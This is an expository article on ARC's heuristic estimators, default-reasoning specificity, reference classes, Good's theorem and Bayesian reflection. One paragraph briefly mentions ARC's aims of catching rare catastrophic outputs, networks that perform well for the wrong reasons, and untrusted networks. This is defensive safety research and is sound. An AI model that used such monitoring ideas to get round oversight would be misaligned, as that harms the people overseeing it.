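# Iterated estimation and error orthogonality: should a heuristic estimate ever be expected to drift?

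## Heuristic estimators and the question of how to refine an estimate

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that estimates the value of a mathematical expression from a set of arguments about it. The arguments need not amount to a proof, and the estimate may change as arguments are added. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed it to give informal mathematical estimation exact rules like those of proof. They listed requirements for such an algorithm but knew of none that met them all.

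### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Mathematicians often have good reason to expect an answer that they cannot prove. The standard example is the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) below a large number N. The prime number theorem implies that about one in every ln N of the integers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so an integer picked at random from that range has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime. The same holds for the integer two places further on. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both are prime, but if the two events were independent, their probabilities would multiply, and there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs. This number grows without limit as N grows, so we would also expect infinitely many twin primes, which is the twin prime conjecture.

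Only the multiplication goes beyond ordinary deduction. Christiano and colleagues call this step the presumption of independence. When nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, they estimate the expected value of XY as the expected value of X times that of Y. They do not present this principle as new, and the mathematician Terence Tao had described essentially the same one in a 2012 blog post.

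The presumption of independence no longer applies once someone finds a connection, and for twin primes there are several. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If the two numbers were independent, the chance that 3 divides neither would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The true chance is 1/3, because x has to avoid two of the three possible remainders, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. The product over all odd primes is about 0.660, which with the doubling raises the original estimate by roughly 30%. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that, for large N, no further correction is needed.

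An estimate of this kind is uncertain in two ways. First, the true count can differ from the estimate by chance. The simple argument predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four, which is no reason to doubt the method. Second, the estimate is defeasible, meaning that a new consideration can overturn it. The same reasoning applied to pairs (x, x + 1) would also give N/(ln N)² pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted only for chance, not for the possibility of discovering a pattern.

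Fermat's last theorem is a less obvious example of a reversal. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive integers, a heuristic argument in the 2022 paper predicts that a solution almost surely exists, though solutions should be very sparse. A search up to a million finds none. The heuristic gave that result a probability of about 5%, so it is suspicious but not decisive. However, algebra shows that one solution generates others by an explicit formula, and closer analysis shows that every large solution must arise this way from smaller ones. Since there are no small solutions, there can be none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

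Heuristic estimates are fragile, but they take far less work than proofs. The twin-prime estimate takes a few lines. The proved results show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, and *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) recounts their history. Yitang Zhang proved the first such result, with a distance of 70,000,000. James Maynard reduced the distance to 600, a collaborative project to 246, and Julia Stadlmann recently to 240. Several later preprints report further improvements, but the twin-prime conjecture requires a distance of 2. In November 2026, following a result by Lee, *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (Gou, Wang and Xu, 2026) derived the full Hardy–Littlewood count, including the correction factor. The derivation assumes the Ratios Conjecture, an unproved prediction about averages of quotients of certain functions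 that encode the primes.

### What a heuristic estimator would do

A formal proof system comes with a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a purported proof of a statement is valid. ARC wants a counterpart for heuristic arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) denotes this estimator by G. It takes a formally specified expression Y and a set of arguments Π = {π₁, …, πₘ}, and outputs a number, G(Y | Π). An argument π is a formal computation or observation about an expression, such as calculating one term in a long sum.

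Just as a verifier does not look for proofs, a heuristic estimator does not look for arguments. It only turns the arguments it is given into an estimate, which can be no more sophisticated than they are. Unlike a verifier, which returns no verdict without a valid proof or disproof, an estimator always returns a number, even when Π is empty. One proof is also enough for a verifier to settle a question, while a heuristic argument settles nothing by itself. If Alice has a reason to think a claim true and Bob has a reason to think it false, the estimator has to merge the two into one estimate, which is why it takes a set of arguments.

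G(Y | Π) also resembles a conditional expectation. In probability theory, E[X | A] is the average value of a random quantity X over the outcomes in which the event A occurs, which makes it the best guess of an observer who knows only that A occurred. Similarly, G(Y | Π) would be the best guess of an observer who has done only the computations in Π. Unlike X, which varies from one outcome to another, Y has a single value fixed by mathematics. The observer is uncertain about it only because most of the computation remains undone. The 2024 paper replaced the expectation sign used in 2022 with the letter G partly to reflect this difference.

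Perhaps the most intuitive analogy, according to Christiano and colleagues, is with subjective probability, which measures an observer's degree of belief. Suppose a machine picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, mints a coin that lands heads with probability p, and tosses it. The probability of heads is 1/2 for someone who knows only this procedure, p for someone who also knows p, and 1 or 0 for someone who saw the coin land. Each probability is reasonable given what that person knows. In this analogy, Π is a state of knowledge, and the estimator is a procedure for extracting an expected value from it.

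### An example with square roots

The 2024 paper illustrates the intended behaviour with a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on through √120. Before any calculation, each of the twenty digits could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate with no arguments should be 20 × 4.5 = 90.

Now let π₁₀₁ be a calculation of the first of these digits. Since √101 = 10.049875…, the digit is 5. It replaces one of the 4.5s and leaves the other nineteen alone:

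G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5

The corresponding digit of √102 is 4, so adding π₁₀₂ returns the estimate to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. Each further digit changes the estimate by the difference between that digit and 4.5. Once all twenty digits are included, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

| Square roots whose sixth digit is known | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|
| none | 90 |
| √101 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 90 |
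| √101 to √108 | 77 |
| √101 to √116 | 90 |
| √101 to √120 | 78 |

The estimate moves toward the true value and then away from it. After eight digits it is 77, only one away from the correct answer. After eight more digits, all correct, it is back at its starting value of 90, twelve away. That starting estimate was reasonable. If the digits were truly random, their sum would have a standard deviation of nearly 13, so a true value of 78 is well within the ordinary range.

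Arguments can also be partial. A proof that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879 leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 as the possible sixth digits. These average 6.5, so the estimate should rise from 90 to 92. If the full calculation then shows that the digit is 5, the estimate should fall to 90.5. The estimate moves further from 78 and then part of the way back, even though the bounds and the response to them were both correct.

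### The requirements of 2022

The digit sum is easy because its terms have no evident bearing on one another. Christiano and colleagues proposed six requirements for an estimator that handles expressions in general. They stated four formally and left the two about irrelevance and independence informal, since nobody has an exact definition of when an argument is irrelevant or when two quantities are unrelated.

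- *Constants.* The estimate of a constant c is c, whatever the arguments. This covers only numbers written out as such. The estimate of 2 · 2 need not be 4 until an argument carries out the multiplication.
- *Linearity.* For constants a and b, G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π). The estimate of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the estimates.
- *Respect for proofs.* Anyone with a proof that Y is at least 0 can turn it into an argument π that keeps the estimate of Y at or above 0, no matter which other arguments accompany π. Together with linearity, this means that a proof that X equals Y can force the two estimates to agree.
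- *Indifference to irrelevant arguments.* An argument with no bearing on Y leaves the estimate of Y unchanged.
- *Indifference to repetition and order.* Supplying an argument twice, or the same arguments in another order, makes no difference.
- *Presumption of independence.* If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

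Even linearity, the simplest of these properties, rules out some estimators. Consider an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds as arguments, and outputs the midpoint between the best bounds proved so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator assigns 1/2 to each. These estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to 1, so the estimator violates linearity. The presumption of independence, with 1/2 as the estimate for both A and B, would have given 1/4 for each product, for a correct total of 1.

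A seventh candidate, the requirement that each new argument bring the estimate closer to the truth, was deliberately left out. No estimator could meet this requirement. In the digit example, a flawless method's estimate gets further from the truth over eight correct calculations in a row, purely by chance. An adversary who chooses which true arguments to supply can usually mislead even an ideal reasoner.

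The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *Research update*, a blog post on the 2024 paper, that its interest in heuristic estimators comes from neural networks. Testing shows how a network behaves on the inputs tried, but it may behave differently on others. Interpretability research, which studies how networks represent concepts internally, tends to depend on strong assumptions about those representations and on people being able to understand them. ARC thinks formal proofs of tight bounds on the interesting behaviour of large networks are out of reach. A heuristic argument would be a formal object, like a proof, so no human would have to understand it. It might also be short where any proof would be enormous, because it would not have to provide certainty. One intended use is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output too rare for random testing to find. According to the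 2022 paper, distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. ARC also hopes to detect inputs on which a network performs well for a different reason than it did in training, and to predict the output of a slow, trusted network from the internal workings of a fast, untrusted one.

### How an estimate should move

In most real cases, arguments arrive one at a time and the estimate has to change as they do. The 2022 paper gives an example with the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. The first heuristic estimate puts the probability of a solution at 2.8%. Ruling out the smallest plausible case lowers it to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution through by any whole number gives another solution, so the cases are not independent, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. The values of both sides of the equation are concentrated towards the lower end of the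 relevant range, which makes a match more likely and raises the estimate to 1.7%. Considering remainders on division by 5 raises it again, to 2.2%. Each step looks reasonable on its own, and the estimate falls twice before rising twice.

The six requirements are little help in judging whether such a sequence of revisions is a good one. They constrain the estimate for any given set of arguments and identify some arguments that should not change it, but an estimator can satisfy them and still start with a wrong estimate and drift towards the truth. For sums and products of the unknown digits in the square-root example, an estimator that treats every unknown digit as if it averaged 7 can meet all six requirements, at least on a plain reading of the informal ones. Its first estimate is 140. As the digits are revealed, the estimate falls sixteen times and rises four times, ending at 78. Anyone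 who expected ordinary digits could have predicted the overall decline.

When new arguments are added to old ones, what should determine how the estimate changes? One old, partial answer is specificity, the rule that a conclusion from narrower information overrides a conflicting one from broader information. In 2024 ARC proposed a different kind of answer in two rules, iterated estimation and error orthogonality, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own later revisions or its own errors.

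## Specificity: why narrower evidence should override broader evidence

In the standard example of specificity, Tweety is a penguin, and there are two rules: birds fly, and penguins do not. Since penguins are birds, the first rule implies that Tweety flies and the second that it does not. Almost everyone follows the second rule.

Researchers in AI read the rules as defaults, which typically hold but allow exceptions, so both can be true. If the rules instead meant that all birds fly and that no penguin does, they would contradict each other as soon as a penguin existed. Anyone who reasons with defaults still needs a way to decide which one applies to Tweety.

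*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that few assumptions are needed to conclude that a narrower rule should override a broader one. Suppose someone accepts two defaults, that birds fly and that penguins do not. If they know only that Tweety is a penguin, they should at least apply the penguin rule and conclude that Tweety does not fly. All penguins are birds, so learning that Tweety is a bird adds no information and should not change that conclusion. If the bird rule won instead, the penguin rule would not apply even to a penguin with nothing unusual about it, and so would have no use.

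### How to define "more specific"

One can get the right answer by manually changing the first rule to "birds fly unless they are penguins". But emus and newly hatched chicks do not fly either, and each new exception means rewriting the general rule. In a large collection of rules, a single addition can force someone to recheck all the others. In the 1980s, several researchers therefore looked for a way to work out the priorities from the rules themselves.

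Some early systems used diagrams that linked each class to its typical properties and to the wider classes containing it. Scott Fahlman's NETL (1979) preferred the conclusion with the shortest path. This works for Tweety at first, because "penguin, does not fly" takes two links and "penguin, bird, flies" takes three. But suppose the diagram classes Tweety as an emperor penguin, a kind of penguin, and also links Tweety directly to "bird". Then the path to "flies" takes two links and the path to "does not fly" takes three. The direct link is true but redundant, and it still helps reverse the answer. David Touretzky replaced the link count with what he called inferential distance, which Poole (1985) discusses in *On the Comparison of Theories*. Under this ordering, the properties of a subclass take precedence over those of a wider class whenever a path of any length leads from the subclass up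 to the wider class.

Poole extended the idea from diagrams to statements of ordinary logic. He treats a default as a hypothesis that one may adopt unless it contradicts the facts. A set of defaults explains a conclusion if the conclusion follows from the defaults and the facts together. In Tweety's case, one set explains flying and another explains not flying. To compare these explanations, Poole divides the facts into necessary ones, such as "penguins are birds", and contingent ones, such as "Tweety is a penguin". He considers what would follow if the contingent facts were different.

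Let N be the necessary facts, let D₁ be a set of defaults that explains the conclusion g₁, and let D₂ be one that explains g₂. The first explanation is more specific than the second if the following holds for every possible fact p, where p is a simple statement such as "Tweety is a bird":

If N, p and D₁ imply g₁, and N, p and D₂ do not imply g₁, then N, p and D₂ imply g₂.

In other words, the first explanation applies only where its rival applies too. The middle condition excludes trivial facts such as "Tweety does not fly", which would give the conclusion without D₁. The penguin explanation passes this test because it requires the fact that Tweety is a penguin, which also makes the bird rule apply. The bird explanation fails because it would apply if Tweety were merely a bird, and the penguin explanation would not. The penguin explanation is therefore strictly more specific, and this follows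 without ranking the two rules by hand.

The definition also covers cases where one class usually, but not always, falls within another. University students are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and university students are typically not employed. The step from student to adult is only a default, but the explanation that starts from being a student is still more specific under the definition.

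Simari and Loui (1992), in *A mathematical treatment of defeasible reasoning and its implementation*, combined Poole's idea with John Pollock's theory of warrant, an account of which conclusions survive the arguments against them. Their one change to the comparison was to set aside facts from which the first conclusion would follow without any defaults, rather than facts from which it would follow using the rival's defaults, as Poole's test does. Wirth and Stolzenburg (2013), in *David Poole's Specificity Revised*, consider the later version more appropriate, though they had not come across a case in which the two give different results.

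Both versions have trouble with longer arguments. Wirth and Stolzenburg constructed a case in which one argument is more specific than a second, and the second more specific than a third, but the first is not more specific than the third. They proposed a new ordering that avoids this. Poole reported another oddity, in which two arguments are each more specific than their rivals, but the two combined are not more specific than the rivals combined. This is odd because a square inside a circle ought to be more specific than a rectangle inside an ellipse. The intuition about Tweety is therefore much firmer than any of these general definitions.

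### The narrowest reference class

The same problem arises with statistics. A reference class is the group whose statistics one uses to judge a single case, and every case belongs to many such groups. The blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach considers a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. One could estimate his chance of dying from the death rate of forty-year-old men or from that of people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach answers, "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." Neither group contains the other, so the rule selects forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, if reliable statistics exist for them.

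In simple cases the rule works well. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Eric, a patient with jaundice. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and nothing else about Eric is relevant, the probability that he has hepatitis should be 0.8. But Eric also belongs to a narrower and much stranger class, made up of Eric and all the jaundiced patients who do not have hepatitis. We know that almost nobody in it has hepatitis, so the rule now puts Eric's probability near zero. One can construct a class like this for almost any case.

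Henry Kyburg, who developed Reichenbach's approach into a formal system, excluded classes formed with "or", such as Eric's. But some genuine statistics concern such classes. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, the only available statistic for Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder, is a rate of 2% among babies who belong to either of two populations. A system that forbids "or" cannot use that statistic. Kyburg also acknowledged that his restrictions did not entirely remove the problem.

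Kyburg's other change deals with vague statistics. Suppose between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, between 0% and 99% of magpies do, and Tweety is now a magpie. The narrowest-class rule gives a nearly useless range of 0 to 0.99. Kyburg's strength rule uses the more precise figure for the wider class unless it conflicts with the figure for the narrower one. The range for birds lies inside the range for magpies, so the strength rule gives 0.7 to 0.8. On this view, a narrow class overrides a broad one only if there is some evidence that it differs.

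Researchers in the statistical and default traditions also borrowed from each other. Loui (1986) modelled a system of defeasible rules on an established system of inductive logic, and the resulting system could rank many competing sets of conclusions without extra explicit knowledge.

### Total evidence and Good's theorem

Neither tradition has yet explained why the narrower class is the better guide. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts an example that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. Somebody draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The probability that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. They then notice a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are face cards. Each probability is correct given the information it uses, so it is not obvious why anyone should prefer the second.

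Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence requires people to use all their available evidence when they calculate a probability. This explains why the penguin rule should override the bird rule. "Tweety is a penguin" already includes the information that Tweety is a bird, so relying only on "Tweety is a bird" would leave out evidence. But the principle itself needs a justification. In 1957 A. J. Ayer objected that if probability is a purely logical relation between a statement and some evidence, a probability based on less evidence is just as correct as one based on more. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Patrick Suppes also objected that statisticians often leave out data because using all of it would be too unwieldy, and that deductive logic has no such principle. Deductive logic does not need one, because further premises cannot undo a valid proof. But further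 premises can undo a default conclusion, so reasoning with defaults does need some rule about what to include.

The statistician I. J. Good replied to Ayer in 1967 with a short proof about decisions. Suppose an agent can choose an act now, or first make a free observation and then choose. Let h stand for the possible states of the world, e for the possible results of the observation, and u(a, h) for the utility of act a in state h. An agent who chooses now must pick one act for all the possible results, so the best expected utility available is

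maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h)

An agent who looks first can pick a different act for each result, and can expect

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h and e) u(a, h)

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because after any result the agent could still pick the act that seemed best beforehand, and will change only if another act now looks better. The two are equal when a single act is best whatever the result.

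For example, suppose a bet on a horse wins or loses $1, and the horse has a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster offers a free forecast, and is equally likely to predict a win or a loss. The horse wins 70% of the time when the tipster predicts a win and 30% of the time when the tipster predicts a loss. Someone who listens will bet only when the tipster predicts a win, and will gain an average of 40 cents per bet. This happens half the time, so the forecast is worth 20 cents in advance. If the two chances had been 60% and 55%, the listener would have bet either way, and the forecast would have been worth nothing.

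Hosiasson, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had reached similar results before Good. Good's proof concerns the decision to gather new evidence, while Carnap's principle concerns evidence one already has. Good answered that consulting one's records is also an observation, so the same proof applies if doing so takes practically no effort. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* also defends the principle using Good's proof.

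Ahmed and Salow set out the proof's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must be free, in time and missed opportunities as well as money. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means that after learning e, the agent's new probability for h is the old probability of h given e. The agent must also expect to do both. The possible pieces of evidence must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that the agent learns exactly one of them. Making the observation must not affect the events on which the success of the acts depends.

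Ahmed and Salow argue that free evidence can do harm when these assumptions fail. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. A glance shows the direction only to within one step, so if the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two bets cost 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the number is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so the observer should buy neither. But after a glance at 53, two of the three remaining numbers are even, so the bet on "even" seems to be worth 67 cents. The observer buys it and loses. The same happens at every position, so anyone who looks is certain to lose 60 cents. Good's proof does not apply because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that some philosophers reject this account of what a glance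 reveals, but the example shows how much Good's result depends on assuming that the pieces of evidence don't overlap.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee holds only on average. The tipster may be wrong on a given day, just as a correct argument can move an estimate away from the truth. The theorem also takes the agent's probabilities as given. It gives a reason to use the mark on Hosiasson's card, but the 1/5 still has to come from statistics on marked cards.

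### What specificity was meant to do

Across these two traditions, specificity has four separate jobs.

- An exception should beat the rule. Information about penguins decides the case of a penguin, whatever is true of birds in general.
- Irrelevant detail should make no difference. A penguin with a ring on its leg is still a penguin that does not fly. Nor does one exception weaken the rule for others, so Tweety is no reason to doubt that a robin flies. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes benchmark problems of both kinds, along with the penguin case itself.
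- The priorities should need no outside ranking. They should follow from how the classes are related, so that people can add new rules without revising the old ones.
- Where neither class contains the other, specificity should stay silent. In another of Poole's examples, Dick is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists. Republicans typically favour defence, and people who favour defence are typically not pacifists. Poole's method gives an ambiguous answer, as he intended.

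Letting exceptions override general rules can conflict with ignoring irrelevant detail. Ringed penguins are a narrower class than penguins, so a rule that simply favored the narrower class would select ringed penguins. Reichenbach avoids this by requiring statistics on the narrower class, and Poole by requiring a default about it. Some theorists propose a general principle called rational monotonicity, which allows a reasoner to keep a conclusion after learning something new, unless the old information already gave reason to think the new statement false. Bacchus and colleagues note that not everyone accepts this principle.

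### Thin data and incomparable classes

Narrow classes often have few members on record. Suppose Reichenbach's patient worked in an unusual trade, and the records contain only five men of his age, illness and trade, one of whom died. The observed death rate is 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%. The rate for all tuberculosis patients would be far more precise, but it describes a group less similar to him. Reichenbach's word "reliable" is meant to address this, but he sets no threshold, and choosing a single class discards any information the others could add. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish this problem of judging one individual from the problem that can arise when statistical tools make predictions about many people.

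Incomparable classes, where neither contains the other, are a more serious difficulty because most real cases involve several. Bacchus and colleagues describe Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. If the only available statistic is that 15% of people with high cholesterol develop heart disease, Fred's probability is 0.15. Then he learns that 9% of heavy smokers develop it, but there are no figures for people with both attributes. With this additional relevant fact, Kyburg's system no longer gives 0.15 and instead allows any probability from 0 to 1.

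Reichenbach's followers commonly accept that no inference is possible in such cases, but Thorn disputes this in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. Bacchus and colleagues also object that Fred still has decisions to make. Their method, random worlds, treats every way the world could be for a large population as equally likely, and does not choose a reference class. It takes the worlds consistent with what is known and finds the share in which a claim is true. The claim's probability is the limit of that share as the population grows. In simple cases, this favors narrower classes without a separate rule. It also combines the figures when classes conflict. A heuristic estimator would need some way to combine conflicting figures too, since it has to output a number for every set of arguments.

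## The Bayesian view: a rational estimate has no expected drift

Specificity is a rule about which estimate the evidence supports. Bayesian probability theory also limits how an estimate may change when new evidence comes in. A Bayesian reasoner has a credence in each statement, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and updates it by conditionalization. She may be sure that tomorrow's evidence will change her credence in rain, but she cannot expect that credence to rise or fall on average. If she expected a rise, she would already have reason to be more confident.

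### The law of iterated expectations

The mathematical basis for this claim is the law of iterated expectations:

E[E[X | G]] = E[X]

Here X is an unknown quantity and G is information that has yet to arrive. The inner expectation, E[X | G], is the estimate of X after G arrives. This estimate is also unknown beforehand, because it depends on what G turns out to be. Under the law, its expected value equals the present estimate.

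The proof is short when there are finitely many possible results, E₁ to Eₙ, and they form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will occur. Assume that each has a probability above zero. For any event A,

Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) P(A | Eᵢ) = Σᵢ P(A and Eᵢ) = P(A)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second works because the results divide A into parts that do not overlap, so the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of A. To get the version for a quantity X, we apply this to each possible value of X, multiply by that value and add up the products. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) explains that the law also holds when there are infinitely many possibilities.

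Suppose a drawer contains two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it. Before the toss, an observer's credence that it is the two-headed coin should be 1/2. The toss will come up heads with probability 3/4, and the observer's credence will then rise to 2/3. It will come up tails with probability 1/4, and the credence will fall to 0. The average of the two later credences is

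3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2

So the observer can predict that her credence will probably rise, but she would gain nothing by raising it now, because a likely rise of 1/6 exactly balances an unlikely fall of 1/2. "No expected drift" means that the average change is zero; a rise and a fall need not be equally likely.

### Drift given the truth

Under this law, credence can still drift given the truth about the coin. If the coin has two heads, every toss will come up heads and the observer's credence can only rise. If the coin is fair, her credence will fall on average. The table shows the average credence in "two-headed" after several tosses of the same coin.

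| Tosses | Average if the coin is two-headed | Average if the coin is fair | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/2 |

If A is true, the expected later credence in A is at least the current credence, P(A). Evidence would be of little use if this were not so. To prove it, let Q be the later credence. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the result Eᵢ given A is P(A | Eᵢ) P(Eᵢ) / P(A), so the average of Q in the cases where A is true is E[Q²] / P(A). The average of Q over all cases is P(A), and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so E[Q²] / P(A) is at least P(A). It is higher unless the evidence is certain to leave the credence unchanged.

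The observer cannot foresee the drift because she does not know which column of the table she is in. Likewise, only someone who knows the sum of the square-root digits can foresee the fall from 90 to 78. If the estimator instead assumes that the digits average 7, it starts at 140, and an observer can foresee the fall without knowing any of the digits.

### Reflection and the martingale property

The law of iterated expectations is a theorem about conditional probabilities. It applies to a person only if her future credences will match the conditional probabilities she has now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule that refers directly to future credences in "Belief and the Will" (1984). According to his reflection principle, present credence in A, given that one's future credence in A will be r, should be r:

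P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

P₀ is credence now and P₁ is credence at a later time. Someone who follows the rule treats her future self as an expert. If she learned only that she will be 70% confident of rain tomorrow evening, she would become 70% confident at once.

Usually she does not know what her future credence will be. But she can list the possible values r and apply the law of total probability, as *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) does for a gambler who sets fair prices for bets:

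P₀(A) = Σᵣ P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) P₀(P₁(A) = r) = Σᵣ r P₀(P₁(A) = r)

The right-hand side is the expected future credence, which therefore equals the present credence. This is called the martingale property, a term from the theory of gambling. A player's fortune in a fair game is a martingale because, however the play has gone so far, the expected fortune after the next round equals the present one.

Michael Goldstein had published a version for expectations in 1983, in which a person's present expectation of a quantity X should equal their present expectation of their later expectation of X. This form is more useful for estimates of sums, counts and other numbers that are not probabilities. In physics, *Quantum Dynamics Happens Only on Paper* (2023) relies on Goldstein's constraint in an account of QBism, which interprets the probabilities in quantum theory as an agent's personal degrees of belief.

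Reflection implies the martingale property in this averaged form, but the averaged form does not imply reflection. Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock is a counterexample. Before glancing at it, the observer has a credence of 1/2 that the hand points to an even number. Afterwards her credence in "even" will be 2/3 if the number is odd and 1/3 if it is even. These average to 1/2, as the martingale property requires. But given that her later credence will be 2/3, the number is certain to be odd, so her present conditional credence in "even" should be 0, not the 2/3 that reflection requires. Given a later credence of 1/3, it should be 1. Huttegger reserves the name "martingale property" for the stronger condition that the best estimate of X given a future estimate is that future estimate.

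A weaker principle, which van Fraassen (1995) called General Reflection, does not need exact numbers. It requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she might later hold. If every possible result would leave her between 60% and 80% confident, she should not be 90% confident now.

### The Dutch book argument

Van Fraassen defended reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee a loss. Assume that someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain considers $60 a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

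Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that tonight's forecast will leave her with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow. Conditional on ending up at 0.8, however, her current credence in rain is only 0.6, perhaps because she thinks she overreacts to forecasts. A bookmaker who knows these figures but nothing about the weather can offer her three transactions.

First, Ruth sells the bookmaker a rain ticket for $60, which matches her present conditional credence. They agree to cancel the sale if her credence does not become 0.8. In a side bet, she receives $10 if her credence becomes 0.8 and pays $10 otherwise, which is fair at a probability of 50%. If her credence does become 0.8, she buys the ticket back for $80, which she will then regard as a fair price.

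| | Credence becomes 0.8, rain | Credence becomes 0.8, no rain | Credence does not become 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the ticket | −$40 | +$60 | $0 |
| Side bet | +$10 | +$10 | −$10 |
| Buying the ticket back | +$20 | −$80 | $0 |
| Ruth's total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

Ruth loses $10 whatever happens. In general, let n be her conditional credence, r the future credence in question and d the probability that she will come to have it. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) shows that the bookmaker gains d(r − n) for each dollar of the ticket's payout. Here the payout is $100, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 = $10. If n is larger than r, the bookmaker takes the opposite side of each bet, and if n equals r, there is nothing to gain.

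David Lewis had already devised a Dutch book of the same form against people who do not conditionalize. His bets depend on whether the person learns a certain piece of evidence, rather than on whether her credence becomes 0.8. Some philosophers reply that a sensible person would foresee the final transaction and refuse the earlier ones. The bookmaker also has to know in advance what odds the person will offer later. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that people who have not committed to those odds can change their minds, so no loss is guaranteed.

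### Cases where reflection gives bad advice

The Dutch book does not establish that everyone should obey reflection, because obeying it is sometimes unreasonable. In David Christensen's example (1991), a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain that she will take it later is also certain that her credence in being able to fly will be 0.99. Under reflection, she should be 99% confident now, even though taking a drug is no evidence that she can fly.

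William Talbott's example from the same year requires only ordinary forgetting. A person is eating spaghetti for dinner and expects to forget this eventually. She will later remember only that she eats spaghetti on 10% of evenings, so her credence that she ate it tonight will be 0.1. Under Reflection, her credence should be 0.1 now, while she is eating it.

Van Fraassen compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will distort his judgement, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He expects his later opinions to differ from his present ones in a predictable direction, and he is right not to adopt them early. If reflection required him to adopt them early, he would no longer have a reason to be tied up.

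Frank Arntzenius (2003) found cases where a person can foresee a change in her credence even though nobody takes a drug or reasons badly. In one, monks toss a fair coin to choose a traveller's route to the city of Shangri-La. If it lands heads, she goes through the mountains and keeps her memories of them. If it lands tails, she goes by sea, and on arrival the monks replace her memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains. On the mountain path, she can see where she is and should be certain that she went that way. Once she arrives, her memories will be exactly what they would have been after the sea route, so her credence that she came through the mountains will drop to 1/2. She can foresee this drop, although nobody will have tampered with her memory.

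In another of his cases, a prisoner has no clock. The light in the cell will stay on all night if a coin landed one way and go off at midnight if it landed the other. Early in the evening, the prisoner's credence that the light will stay on is 1/2. At half past eleven the light will still be on however the coin landed, but the prisoner won't be sure that midnight hasn't passed. Seeing the light on will therefore seem to be some evidence that it will stay on all night, and the prisoner's credence will have risen above 1/2. The prisoner can predict this rise early in the evening.

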